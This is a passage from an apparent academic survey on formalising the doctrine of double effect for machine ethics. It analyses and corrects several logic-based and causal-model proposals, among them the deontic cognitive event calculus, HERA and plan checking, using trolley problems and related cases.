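They prefer this to a but-for test, which the next section covers, because of cases with a backup cause. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own rock if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, so a but-for test does not count her throw as a cause. But the chain from her throw to the broken bottle exists whether or not Billy is ready to throw.

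The chain leaves out the most important good effect in the trolley cases, which is that a crash does *not* happen. Berreby and colleagues therefore add a definition of prevention. An event E1 prevents an event E2 if

- E1 ends a fluent from which a chain of possible effects and preconditions leads to E2,
- every other precondition of E2 holds, and
- E2 does not occur.

They call an event undesirable if it ends a fluent that represents someone's right, such as being alive, and desirable if it brings such a fluent about. The means condition then becomes four rules, because an action can cause or prevent the event that does the harm, and this event can in turn cause or prevent another. An action is impermissible if

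1. it causes an undesirable event that causes a desirable one,
2. it causes an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable one,
3. it prevents a desirable event that prevents an undesirable one, or
4. it prevents a desirable event that causes another desirable one.

Rule 2 is the one that applies to the push. The push causes the train to crash into the man, which is undesirable because it kills him. That crash also takes the train off section 2, from which a chain of possible runs leads to section 4 and a crash with the five. The five are on section 4 and the train never hits them, so the crash with the man prevents the crash with the five.

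In the switch case, the action causes a crash with the workman, but this crash only takes the train off section 3 of the side track, and no causal chain leads from there to the five. Throwing the switch prevents the crash with the five by taking the train off the main track at the start. None of the four rules applies, so the program permits the act. This is a real advance on the earlier program because no one had to specify which killing was a means.

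Rules 3 and 4 can never apply as printed. Both require the action to prevent an event, and both require that same event to cause or prevent something else. But a prevented event does not occur, and by the definitions only an event that occurs can cause or prevent anything. The rules were presumably meant for agents who do harm by blocking something good, such as a delivery of medicine. The test misses this kind of harm unless the model also contains an undesirable event that the blocking brings about.

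The other conditions are simpler. An act fails the act condition if it is undesirable in itself. Pushing passes because its only direct effect is to move someone, and Berreby and colleagues contrast it with stealing and lying. For proportion, they compare the number of people in a harmful event with the number in a beneficial one. Harming one person to save five passes, and if the numbers on the two tracks are swapped, the program forbids the switch. But the rules compare events in pairs and don't add up the deaths. If an action killed three people in each of two crashes to prevent one crash that would kill five, each comparison would be three against five, so the action would pass even though it killed six people to save five.

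Berreby and colleagues have no separate condition for intention. They treat using an event as a means and intending it as the same thing, at least until someone models intentions explicitly. So a bystander who throws the switch because she hates the workman gets the same verdict as one who regrets his death, and the two bombers get the same verdict as each other.

The rules also get Oscar's case wrong, which is more worrying because that case concerns only means. Suppose we extend the model so that the side track loops back to the five, with the man on section 3 of the side track and the heavy object on section 4. The crash with the man takes the train off section 3. A chain of possible runs leads from there through section 4 and round to the five. The object would stop the train on section 4, but the definition of the chain considers only which events could lead to which, not whether anything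 would block the train. The man's death therefore counts as preventing the five deaths, and the program forbids Oscar's act along with Ned's. Adding "the section ahead is clear" as a precondition of running wouldn't help, since the rules check for missing preconditions only at the final crash.

The printed rule also fails to specify when a precondition has to be missing, so one that is missing at *any* moment cancels a prevention. Suppose the model lets the five walk off the track once the train has stopped. They are then no longer on section 4, so a precondition of their crash is missing, and the man's death no longer counts as preventing theirs. The success of the rescue thus lets the push pass the means condition. Restricting the rule to the moments when the crash could have occurred would probably fix this. The problem with Oscar is harder to fix, because the program would have to work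 out what the train would have done if the man had not been there.

### Adding belief, obligation and intention

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord begin with a different criticism of the earlier programs. The doctrine depends on what an agent intends, and they argue that ordinary logic cannot represent intentions properly. In their example, someone knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that the killer is Moe. Moe is in fact the owner. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, we can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the person does know that the killer is Moe, which is a contradiction.

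Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, blocks such replacements. It adds operators to the event calculus, including K for knowledge, B for belief, I for intention and O for obligation. I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t, and O(a, t, σ, φ) means that a ought to bring about φ in situation σ. The set Γ contains the axioms, which state all the model's assumptions about the world and the agent. Γ ⊢ φ means that φ follows from these axioms, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it does not. A function μ gives each fluent a utility at each time, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones.

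An action α complies with the doctrine if it meets conditions F1 to F4.

F1 is the act condition, and in words it requires that the action is not forbidden. The printed formula is

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t))

The part after the first ¬ means that the agent ought not to do α, or that α is forbidden. With the ¬, it means that α is not forbidden. The whole formula therefore requires that the axioms *fail* to prove that α is not forbidden. An action that the axioms expressly allow would fail F1, and one that they forbid would pass. Deleting the first ¬ makes the formula match the verbal statement.

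F2 is the proportion condition. The net utility has to exceed a threshold γ:

Γ ⊢ Σ (y = t+1 to H) [ Σ (f in α_I) μ(f, y) − Σ (f in α_T) μ(f, y) ] > γ

Here α_I is the set of fluents that the action starts, α_T is the set that it ends, and H is the horizon, the last moment that counts.

In the simulation, a death has utility −1 and everything else has 0, so being alive adds nothing to the total. The total can be positive only if a negative utility is subtracted, so the deaths the action prevents must belong to α_T, the fluents that it ends. With five saved and one killed, that gives −1 − (−5) = +4 for each moment. But in the event calculus, an event ends a fluent that was true, and the five were never dead. On a strict reading, then, α_T contains no deaths, the total is −1 for each moment, and F2 forbids the switch as well as the push.

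Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their simulation both with and without the action, so perhaps they counted the difference between the two runs. That would be sensible, but it isn't in the definition, and it adds a comparison with what would have happened without the action.

The horizon H is also a problem. They suggest that a larger H gives a stronger version of the doctrine. That is true of the conditions that must hold at every moment up to H, but F2 sums utilities, so a larger H can make it easier to satisfy. With a threshold of 0.5, a gain of 0.1 per moment fails over five moments (a total of 0.5) and passes over six (0.6). If the horizon is infinite, which they allow, any permanent net gain passes, however small.

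F3 is the intention condition and has two parts. F3a requires that the agent intends at least one good effect, and that F2 would still hold without the other good effects. F3b requires that for every bad effect f,

Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y))

so that the axioms do not prove that the agent intends it. The same goes for ending something good. An agent whose bad intentions nobody has written down therefore passes F3b by default.

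F4 is the means condition. With the symbol ▷ for "is a means to", it requires that for every bad fluent f_b and good fluent f_g,

Γ ⊢ ¬ ▷(Holds(f_b, t₁), Holds(f_g, t₂))

There are three more versions for effects that consist in something *not* holding, such as a person not being dead.

A fifth condition, F5, would require the agent to wish that the situation were different and that she did not have to act. It would rule out a bystander who is delighted to have an excuse to use a runaway trolley. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider this an important part of the doctrine, but they leave it out because it needs a computationally hard kind of reasoning about hypothetical situations. Four years later, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) still left it for future work.

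### Taking the victim out of the axioms

The ▷ in F4 is the most original part of the method. The idea is to remove the people and objects involved in the harm and see whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the harm was a side effect; otherwise it was a means.

The definition uses two pieces of notation. ⊙(f) is the set of names in a fluent f, so ⊙(hungry(jack)) is {jack}. ⊗(Γ, θ) is the set of formulas in Γ that do *not* contain any name in the set θ. According to the text of the paper, we remove the formulas that contain the entities involved in f and check whether g changes. The printed test is

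Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)

and this subtracts the wrong set. Suppose Γ consists of four statements: the trolley is on track 1, P1 is at position 4, P3 is on the bridge, and the agent pushes P3. The harm is P3's death, so θ = {P3}, and ⊗(Γ, θ) is the first two statements. If we subtract those from Γ, we are left with the two statements about P3, when the point was to get rid of them. The test should use ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) by itself.

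The program probably implemented the test as described in words rather than the printed formula. The formula would remove the trolley from the axioms, so nothing would kill P1 and the push would pass F4, but the push fails F4 in the reported results.

With the correction, the test works on both trolley cases. For the push, we remove every formula that names the man, including the one in which the agent pushes him. The trolley then kills the people on the track, so his death was a means. For the switch, we remove every formula that names the lone workman. The formula for throwing the switch doesn't name him, so it stays. The trolley still turns and the people on the main track survive, so his death was not a means.

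The test also handles Ned and Oscar, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not run those cases. Without the man on the loop, nothing slows Ned's train, while Oscar's train hits the heavy object. The test does better here than Berreby and colleagues' rules because the program recomputes what the train does without the man.

But the test succeeds with Oscar only if the axioms give the object's position separately. If they locate it only with the statement "the object is behind the man", removing the man also removes that statement. The object then has no position, the train runs on, and Oscar's action fails the test. If the axioms call the switch "the switch belonging to P3", removing P3 also removes the act of throwing it, and the test counts the workman's death as a means to saving the others. Neither wording changes what causes what. A designer who knows about the problem can choose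 the names carefully, but to do so she needs some independent idea of the right answer.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the definition is "far from perfect" and give an example in which two effects share an object. The first effect is hitting a window with a bat, and the second is the window breaking. Removing everything in the first effect also removes the window, so it doesn't break.

They treat this as a loss of intuitiveness, but it would be a severe problem in medicine. Suppose a drug makes a patient nauseous today and cures her infection next week. The nausea is a bad effect, and the formula for it names the patient. Removing every formula that names her leaves no one to cure, so if whatever cannot be derived counts as false, the cure does not hold. The test then classifies the nausea as a means to the cure, and F4 forbids the prescription. The same happens whenever an earlier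 harm and a later benefit fall on the same person.

The opposite mistake occurs when the victim is also the source of the danger. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a simulation in which an AI that controls guns lets the police shoot a gunman, because the doctrine permits killing him to save four officers. The program proves this in 3 seconds, but the short paper does not set out the proof. Entity removal would count the gunman's death as a side effect of saving the officers, because without him nobody threatens them and they live. But the police shoot him in order to stop him. Many people would agree that the police may shoot, as Aquinas did for self-defense, but the test would reach that verdict because removing the victim also removes the threat.

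Removal is also too coarse to avoid the problem of closeness. It takes away the man, his body and his death together, so it cannot distinguish needing him to die from needing him to be in the way.

### The simulation

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* reports a test on two trolley cases with fewer people than the usual story. Two people, P1 and P2, are at positions 4 and 5 on the first track. In one case, the agent can switch the trolley to a second track, where P3 is at position 3. In the other, the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of the first track. The threshold γ is 0.5. If preventing a death counts as +1, each act totals 2 − 1 = +1 per moment and passes F2.

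| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | holds | fails |

Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, and all three hold in both. Only F4 separates the cases.

Oddly, the push passes F3b. The agent pushes a man, P3, in front of a trolley so that his body will stop it, yet the program finds no intention to harm him. The designers put an obligation to save P1 and P2 into the axioms. Under a rule of the calculus, an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it believes it is in a certain situation and correctly believes that it has the obligation in that situation. The agent therefore intends to save P1 and P2. It has no obligation to kill P3, so the program derives no intention to kill him.

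Govindarajulu and Bringsjord defend stating the obligation explicitly by comparing it to experiments in which people are explicitly asked to save the pair, though they would prefer to derive it from more basic premises. Either way, a rule that produces intentions only from duties cannot capture Foot's point that a person who intends an end also intends the means she chooses, nor can it account for someone who intends something she has no duty to do, such as killing the workman she hates. The Terror Bomber would pass F3b until somebody added his intention to the axioms by hand. The logic can represent intentions, which Berreby and colleagues' program cannot, but it has no good way to determine what they are.

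The run times are encouraging for models of about 40 formulas, but we can't infer much from them about larger models. In first-order logic, which this calculus contains, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula follows from a set of axioms, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect to run into efficiency problems. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sketches an algorithm to help with part of the proof search.

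The method also cannot handle uncertainty. F2 requires a proof that the net utility exceeds the threshold. Suppose the man on the bridge would certainly die but had only a 60% chance of stopping the trolley. The expected score would be 0.6 × 5 − 1 = +2, but the formulas cannot represent the 60% probability. Members of the group soon started work on this problem. *Strength Factors* (2017) presents an uncertainty system for a logic of this type. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers an AI that receives conflicting reports, some with a level of likelihood, and must use a version of the doctrine to make an ethical recommendation. This helps an agent that is unsure of the facts, but it does not solve the problems of shared objects or unstated intentions.

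According to *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu claim that some machines are already artificial moral agents. The double-effect simulation only weakly supports this claim. It covers two cases whose answers the designers knew, and only one of the four conditions distinguishes them.

### What a system has to reveal

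Most AI systems are not sets of logical axioms, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also ask what information anyone would need from another kind of system to verify that it complies with the doctrine. They think nobody can verify a black box, but that it is possible, at least in theory, to verify a white box, whose intentions, beliefs and knowledge can be inspected at any moment.

Their gray box requirement lies in between. For any agent a, time t and proposition φ, an observer must be able to assert the following whenever it is true:

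- I(a, t, φ) or ¬I(a, t, φ), that the system does or does not intend φ
- ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ), which they list under the heading "prohibitions", although it means that φ is *not* forbidden

This minimum is enough for F1 and F3, but F4 also requires a model of causes, and F2 requires utilities.

They sketch how a planner might meet the requirement. In a STRIPS-style planner, a state is a set of facts, and each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. The planner's intention is known because the designer gives it an explicit goal. The prohibitions come from a ranking of actions from forbidden to obligatory. They propose that an effect e₁ is a means to an effect e₂ if e₁ is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds e₂.

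This definition fails to count the man's death as a means in the footbridge case. The plan has one action, the push, which adds "the man is dead" and "the trolley has stopped" together. Because no later action follows, nothing in the plan can count as a means. Splitting the push into smaller movements wouldn't help, because the step that matters is the collision, which the agent doesn't perform.

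The definition also counts some harms as means when they are not. Suppose a bystander at the switch turns the trolley, covers the dead workman with her coat, and then unlocks a gate so that the five can leave the tracks. Covering the body has "the workman is dead" as a precondition, and a later action makes "the five are off the tracks" true. His death therefore counts as a means to their leaving, even though the gate would have opened if he had lived. A better definition would require a chain of effects and preconditions leading from the harm to the benefit, and would also cover events that nobody performs. Berreby and colleagues' rules for consequences already have both features.

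Their other sketch concerns POMDPs, a common model for an agent that acts on incomplete observations and tries only to maximize a reward. A state in a POMDP has no parts, so there are no separate good and bad effects to examine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest splitting each state into variables, scoring the variables separately and adding explicit goal states. The system would then have intentions in the required sense, but only because its designers had added goals. A system that learned to maximize reward without such goals would still fail the requirement.

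The paper on mass shootings applies the same requirement to people. Bringsjord and colleagues want an AI that guards a gun to be able to find out whether the person holding the gun intends to use it and whether that use is forbidden. Designers can look up a planner's goal, but the AI would have to infer a person's goal from what the person does, and some people with different intentions, like the two bombers, do exactly the same things.

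## Testing for means by asking what would have happened without the harm

Berreby and colleagues' rules don't determine what would have happened if the victim had survived, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test removes the whole victim instead of just the harm. In a causal model, we can apply a but-for test by intervening on the harm alone. If the good effect disappears, the harm was a means to it. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect. When a drug causes nausea today and a cure next week, this test correctly classifies the nausea as a side effect, because setting the nausea to false leaves the patient, the drug and the cure unchanged.

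The software library HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") applies the doctrine in this way. It builds on a formal semantics that Bentzen proposed for actions, causes, intentions and utilities, in which the doctrine permits an action exactly when a certain formula is true. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes the library and IMMANUEL, a robot that uses it to explain moral verdicts to people.

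### The doctrine as five formulas

Dennis and her co-author Michael Fisher give the conditions in a compact form, taken from a re-implementation of HERA called Juno. A model has these parts:

- A, B and C are the actions, the background facts and the consequences, each of which is true or false.
- F is the set of mechanisms, with one equation for each consequence and no circles.
- u gives each action, fact and consequence a utility.
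- I is the intention relation, which pairs each action with the consequences that the agent intends by it.
- W is a set of situations. In each situation w, the agent takes exactly one action.

Write F, w ⊨ x for "x is true in situation w". Then x is a but-for cause of y, written x ⇝ y, if

F, w ⊨ x,  F, w ⊨ y  and  (F, w)¬x ⊨ ¬y

where (F, w)¬x is the same situation after an intervention that makes x false. An action a is permissible if it meets five conditions:

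1. u(a) ≥ 0
2. ∀c. (a, c) ∈ I → u(c) > 0
3. ∃c. (a, c) ∈ I ∧ u(c) > 0
4. ∀x, y. (x ⇝ y ∧ 0 > u(x)) → 0 > u(y)
5. Σ u(c) > 0, summing over the consequences that occur

The doctrine of double effect permits an act only if it meets five conditions. The act must not be bad in itself (1). The agent must intend nothing bad (2) and something good (3). No bad consequence may cause a good one (4), and the good consequences must outweigh the bad ones overall (5).

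For the switch, let D mean that the workman dies and L that the five live, with u(throw) = 0, u(D) = -1 and u(L) = +5. The bystander intends only L. The mechanisms are

D := throw  
L := throw

Conditions 1, 2 and 3 hold, and the total is 5 - 1 = +4. Only D has a negative utility, so condition 4 depends on what D causes. As before, setting D to false leaves L true, so the formulas permit the act.

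For the footbridge, let D mean that the trolley hits and kills the man. The mechanisms are

D := push  
L := D

Setting D to false now makes L false too. So D ⇝ L, and condition 4 fails because something with utility -1 has caused something with utility +5. The other four conditions hold exactly as before. (The result depends on using one variable for the collision and the death, which is the problem of closeness again.)

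Ned's case has the same mechanisms as the footbridge case, while Oscar's has those of the switch case, because the heavy object would slow his train even if the man weren't there. Condition 4 therefore forbids Ned's act and permits Oscar's. The but-for test tells this grade two pair apart, as long as someone supplies the right mechanisms.

### Where the formulas are too strict

The printed formulas don't quite match their descriptions. The description of condition 2 allows an intended consequence to be neutral, but the formula requires it to be good. The mismatch in condition 4 is more serious, because the formula doesn't allow a bad consequence to cause even a neutral one. Suppose the model of the switch includes an ambulance that comes for the workman, with utility 0. His death causes the ambulance to come, and because 0 is not negative, the formula forbids the switch.

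The 2017 version by Lindner and colleagues avoids this. It rules out only cases in which

cᵢ ⇝ cⱼ ∧ 0 > u(cᵢ) ∧ u(cⱼ) > 0

where cᵢ and cⱼ are both consequences of the action. But this is still too strict, since it covers every good effect and not just the ones that the agent is after. If the workman's life insurance pays his sister, his death has caused something good. The switch is then impermissible, even if the bystander has never heard of the sister.

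Dennis and Fisher ran into a different problem with their smart home, which would not evacuate people from a fire. At night, people could leave only if they could see. In the model, having the lights on had a utility of -1, because it used electricity, and people being safe had a utility of +10. The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and get everyone out. But the lights let people see, which let them leave and be safe, so the small electricity cost was a means to saving their lives. Condition 4 has no exception for small harms, so it would have forbidden the evacuation even if people being safe had a utility of ten million.

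(As printed, the example also fails conditions 2 and 3. It lists the lights being on, at -1, as an intended consequence. The only other intended consequence is people leaving the house, which has no utility listed.)

Dennis and Fisher lean toward treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and since nobody's escape depends on the electricity bill, turning them on would no longer violate condition 4. This is reasonable for electricity, but a designer could do the same with the footbridge by making the collision neutral and adding the death as a further consequence on which nothing depends. Nothing in the formulas rules out this change while allowing the one for electricity.

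Another option is to count only effects on people. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) applies the same but-for test to Kant's principle never to treat a person merely as a means. On the paper's main reading, an agent uses someone as a means if something that affects that person causes one of the agent's goals. This is allowed only if some goal also benefits the person and no goal harms them. The electricity cost doesn't affect anyone, so it would not make the evacuation impermissible. The principle also permits amputating a leg to save the patient's life, which condition 4 forbids if losing a leg has negative utility. But it is very demanding in other ways. If Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia, he acts impermissibly unless Alice's happiness is also one of his goals.

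### Checking a plan of several steps

A robot usually has to choose a sequence of actions. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel argue that judging each action separately can give the wrong result, because an action that temporarily lowers utility may be necessary for a much better outcome. They therefore apply the doctrine to the whole plan.

Their planning tasks consist of an initial state, a goal and a list of actions with preconditions and effects. Some actions are the agent's, and others, such as the trolley's advance, happen at fixed times. Every action and every fact has a utility. A plan is permissible if

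- no step is bad in itself,
- at least one goal is good and none is bad,
- no bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal, and
- the utilities of the facts in the final state add up to more than 0.

We test whether a bad fact is a means by removing it from the effects of some of the steps that produce it, then running the plan again. If a later step has become impossible, we skip it and continue. The bad fact is a means if the plan no longer reaches the goal for at least one choice of steps.

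Suppose the railing on the footbridge has a gate, and the bystander's plan is to open the gate and push the man through it. The trolley arrives after the push and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The goal is that the five are alive. To keep the attention on means, let both steps have utility 0. (Lindner and colleagues give pushing a utility of -1, so in their own model the push also fails for being bad in itself.)

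| Version of the plan | After step 1 | After step 2 | After the trolley arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | gate open, man on bridge | gate open, man dead on track | five alive |
| "Man dead on track" deleted from step 2 | gate open, man on bridge | gate open, man on bridge | five dead |
| "Gate open" deleted from step 1 | gate shut, man on bridge | push skipped, man on bridge | five dead |

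The final state scores 5 - 1 = +4. But the plan fails if the man's death is deleted, so his death is a means and the plan is impermissible. The open gate is also a means, but it is neutral, so using it does not violate the doctrine. The sister's insurance payment would not make the plan impermissible either, because the test counts only means to the agent's goals.

*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach as reducing permissibility to model checking. A model checker is a program that works out whether a formula is true of a model of a system. Here the formula expresses the ethical principle, and the program evaluates it on the plan. Rerunning a plan with an effect deleted requires the whole planning task, not just the states the plan went through, so the approach is still not a trace rule. Krarup and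 colleagues also let a user propose an alternative plan and see how its verdict differs. In their example, a robot that wants an elderly man to exercise can lie to him or beg him, and the system explains that only the lie is bad in itself.

The test has to allow a choice of steps because more than one step can produce the same effect. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Deleting the light from only one step leaves the object visible, so the light must be deleted from both to show that it was needed. The simpler rule of always deleting the effect from every step fails when a plan presses a toggle switch twice. Deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state as in the original plan, while deleting only one changes the result.

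In the worst case a program has to try every combination, and an effect that appears in 20 steps has more than a million of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan against the doctrine is co-NP-complete. This means that one bad combination is enough to show that a plan is impermissible, but probably no method can quickly confirm, for every permissible plan, that no bad combination exists.

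One gap in the definition that matters for the doctrine is that it considers only harms still present at the end. If an agent knocks out a guard to get his keys and the guard wakes up before the last step, the final state contains no harm, so the plan satisfies the means condition. For a related principle, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a permanent fact to record that a harm has happened. That wouldn't work here, because nothing in the plan depends on the record, so deleting it never makes the plan fail.

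The definition also deletes effects only from the agent's own steps. This works for the paper's footbridge case because in its model the push itself kills the man, before the trolley arrives. In Ned's case, the train kills the man, so there is nothing to delete from Ned's plan, and the plan passes. Applying the deletions to the train's movements as well would fix this.

### One decision rule with different inputs

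HERA and the plan checker both reject any act or plan that violates the means condition, however much good it would do. Rothfus (2025), in *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, offers a different way to compare the doctrine with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts only by their outcomes. He represents trolley problems as extended structural causal models, in which consequentialist theories and theories inspired by double effect can use the same decision rule with different inputs.

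Suppose a consequentialist and a follower of the doctrine both judge the trolley cases by adding up the effects and acting if the total is above 0. On the footbridge, the consequentialist counts five lives saved and one lost, and gets 5 - 1 = 4. The follower of the doctrine might multiply a harm by six whenever it is a means, and get 5 - 6 = -1. At the switch, the death is a side effect, so both get 4 and they disagree only about the push.

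Weights like these would also permit getting people out of the smart home, where the total would be 10 - 6 = +4. But they would permit pushing one man to save seven, since 7 - 6 = +1. Anyone who thinks no number of lives could justify the push would need an infinite weight, and applying that weight to every harm would again rule out getting people out of the smart home. Using the weights also requires knowing which harms are means, so any mistake in the but-for test would affect the totals too.

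### Two people pushed

Suppose that two heavy men are standing on the footbridge and that either of them would be enough to stop the trolley. The bystander pushes both off with one shove. The mechanisms are

D₁ := push  
D₂ := push  
L := D₁ ∨ D₂

If we set either D₁ or D₂ to false, the other is still true, so the five still live. Neither death is a but-for cause of the rescue, so condition 4 holds. The total is 5 - 2 = +3, and the remaining conditions hold as before. Under these formulas, the bystander may push two men even though she may not push one.

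The duty to minimize harm doesn't obviously help. Pushing one man would be less harmful, but the formulas forbid it. A program that looks for the best permitted act would choose pushing both men (+3) over doing nothing (0).

HERA's designers knew that their definition of a cause was simple. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, some of which let several facts together count as a cause, but they consider these irrelevant to their examples. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that the but-for definition fails when someone shoots a man who is already dying of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of his death, because the poison would have killed him anyway, but the fact that "he was shot or poisoned" is.

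The same idea works for the two men, because "D₁ or D₂" is false only if both men survive. We can therefore repair condition 4 by testing sets of harms. For every set X of bad consequences that occur, and every good consequence y that occurs, require

(F, w)¬X ⊨ y

where ¬X makes every member of X false at once. With X = {D₁, D₂}, L is false, so the push fails. The repaired test still permits a bystander at the switch to turn the trolley toward two workmen, because L := throw and the five live even if both workmen survive.

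Ten harms form 1,023 non-empty sets, but a program can often avoid trying them all. If undoing a harm can never make the good effect more likely, as with the two men, the program only needs to try undoing all the harms together. If effects can cancel out, as with the two presses of the toggle switch, it must also try the smaller sets.

The plan checker tries different combinations of steps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because it deletes only one fact at a time. Its verdict therefore depends on how the designer names the deaths. If "the first man is dead" and "the second man is dead" are separate facts, deleting either leaves the other man to stop the trolley. If the designer instead uses one fact, "there is a dead man on the track", the checker can delete it from both pushes and forbid the plan.

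### Harms with a backup

Testing sets of harms does not help if something harmless would have achieved the same result. Suppose the bystander pushes one man, but an automatic barrier further along would have stopped the trolley anyway. The man's death is not a but-for cause of the rescue, and there is no second harm to add to the set. In the version by Dennis and Fisher, the five count as +5 because they are alive at the end, so the formulas permit a pointless killing. The version by Lindner and colleagues counts only consequences that would not have happened without the action. The five would have lived anyway, so their survival does not count in favor of the push, and the push is not permitted.

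But the restriction to such consequences creates its own loophole. In another of their cases, an overloaded boat is sinking, and all four people aboard will drown unless the crew throw the biggest one overboard, which would save the other three. Since he dies either way, throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and HERA permits it. Some people would accept this verdict because throwing him overboard leaves him no worse off. The same reasoning, though, would let the bystander push a man off the footbridge if the man had already swallowed a fatal poison and the model recorded only whether he died that day.

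More elaborate definitions of cause handle backups better. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* discusses an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith while Black is ready to step in if Jones does not. Under the paper's definition, Jones's action is still a cause of Smith's death. One way to get this result is to imagine that Jones does not poison Smith and that Black still does nothing, as in the actual case.

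Replacing the but-for test with a definition like this could give the wrong answer in Oscar's case. Suppose the man in front of the heavy object absorbs most of the impact, so that the train barely touches the object. If we hold the object's small contribution fixed and remove the man, the train keeps going. His death then counts as a cause of the rescue, and the means condition forbids Oscar's act. But his death was called a side effect because Oscar's plan would have worked just as well without him. Including harmless events in the sets would cause the same mistake, because undoing both collisions leaves nothing to slow the train. When judging whether a harm is a means, what would have happened without it can matter more than what physically produced the outcome.

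### When the causes are the same

None of these changes helps with a grade three pair, such as Gould's two mission planners, because the mechanisms are the same for both. If the deaths frighten the enemy into surrendering, condition 4 forbids even the Strategic Bomber's raid, although his plan does not rely on the deaths. If the deaths have no effect on the war, both raids meet condition 4.

HERA can still give the planners different verdicts, because the intention relation I is a separate part of the model. If the Terror Bomber's entry in I includes the deaths, condition 2 forbids his raid. The plan checker can separate the two by their goals. Deleting the deaths doesn't affect the Strategic Bomber's plan if his goal is to destroy the site, but it makes the Terror Bomber's plan fail if his goal is an early surrender brought about by terror. Either way, the designer has to enter the aim by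 hand. If she enters "destroy the site" for both planners, both raids pass.

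## Testing for intention in a causal model

Other researchers have tried to calculate an agent's aim from what she wants and what she believes about causes, instead of having a designer enter it by hand. On their account, an agent intends an outcome if another action would serve her just as well were that outcome guaranteed anyway. If the five were certain to be saved, the bystander at the switch would have no reason to touch it, so she intends to save them. But she would still have reason to turn the trolley if the workman were certain to die, so she does not intend his death.

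This test adds the harm to a scenario in which the agent did something else, whereas a but-for test removes the harm from a scenario in which she acted.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner made the idea precise in 2018, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by the causal models that she considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility for every way things could turn out. Let V(a) be the expected utility of an action a. Let V(a′, Y as under a) be the expected utility of doing a′ instead, while an intervention holds every variable in the set Y at the value it would have had under a. The agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing a if some set Y that contains O meets two requirements:

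1. V(a) ≤ V(a′, Y as under a), where a′ is the best alternative.
2. No smaller set taken from Y satisfies that inequality.

The modeler chooses a reference set of alternatives to compare. For the trolley cases, we can start with just one alternative, doing nothing.

The utilities here are the agent's own, whereas +5 and -1 have so far been scores for judging the act from outside. Suppose the bystander cares about lives in the same proportions, so her utility is 5L - D.

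At the switch, the equations are D = A and L = A. Throwing the switch is worth 5 - 1 = 4 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. If an intervention guarantees the rescue, doing nothing is worth 5. Since 4 ≤ 5, she intends the rescue. If an intervention guarantees only the death, doing nothing is worth -1, which is less than 4, so the death alone fails the first requirement. If an intervention guarantees both, doing nothing is worth 5 - 1 = 4, which meets the first requirement. But the rescue alone already meets it, so the pair fails the second requirement, and she does not intend the death.

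On the footbridge, the equations are D = A and L = D. Pushing is again worth 4. To guarantee the death is to suppose that the trolley hits and kills the man although nobody pushed him. The second equation still holds, so the trolley stops, the five live, and not pushing is worth 5 - 1 = 4. Since 4 ≤ 4, she intends his death. She also intends the rescue, because guaranteeing it makes not pushing worth 5. (Both models use one variable for the collision and the death, and the next section separates them.)

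The footbridge verdict depends on a tie, which is a little uncomfortable. If pushing takes effort worth -0.1, the push is worth 3.9 and the verdict stands. But if the bystander enjoys pushing people and this adds 0.1, the push is worth 4.1, and guaranteeing the death raises the alternative only to 4. Guaranteeing the rescue raises it to 5, so the rescue is enough by itself and no minimal set contains the death. Under this test, a bystander who enjoys the push therefore does not intend to kill anyone.

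We can repair this by giving her enjoyment its own variable. Guaranteeing both the death and the enjoyment makes not pushing worth 4.1. Guaranteeing only one of them is not enough, so she intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner needed a similar repair for a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. Guaranteeing the grades guarantees the job too, so the definition implied that she did not intend to get the job. They fixed this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment.

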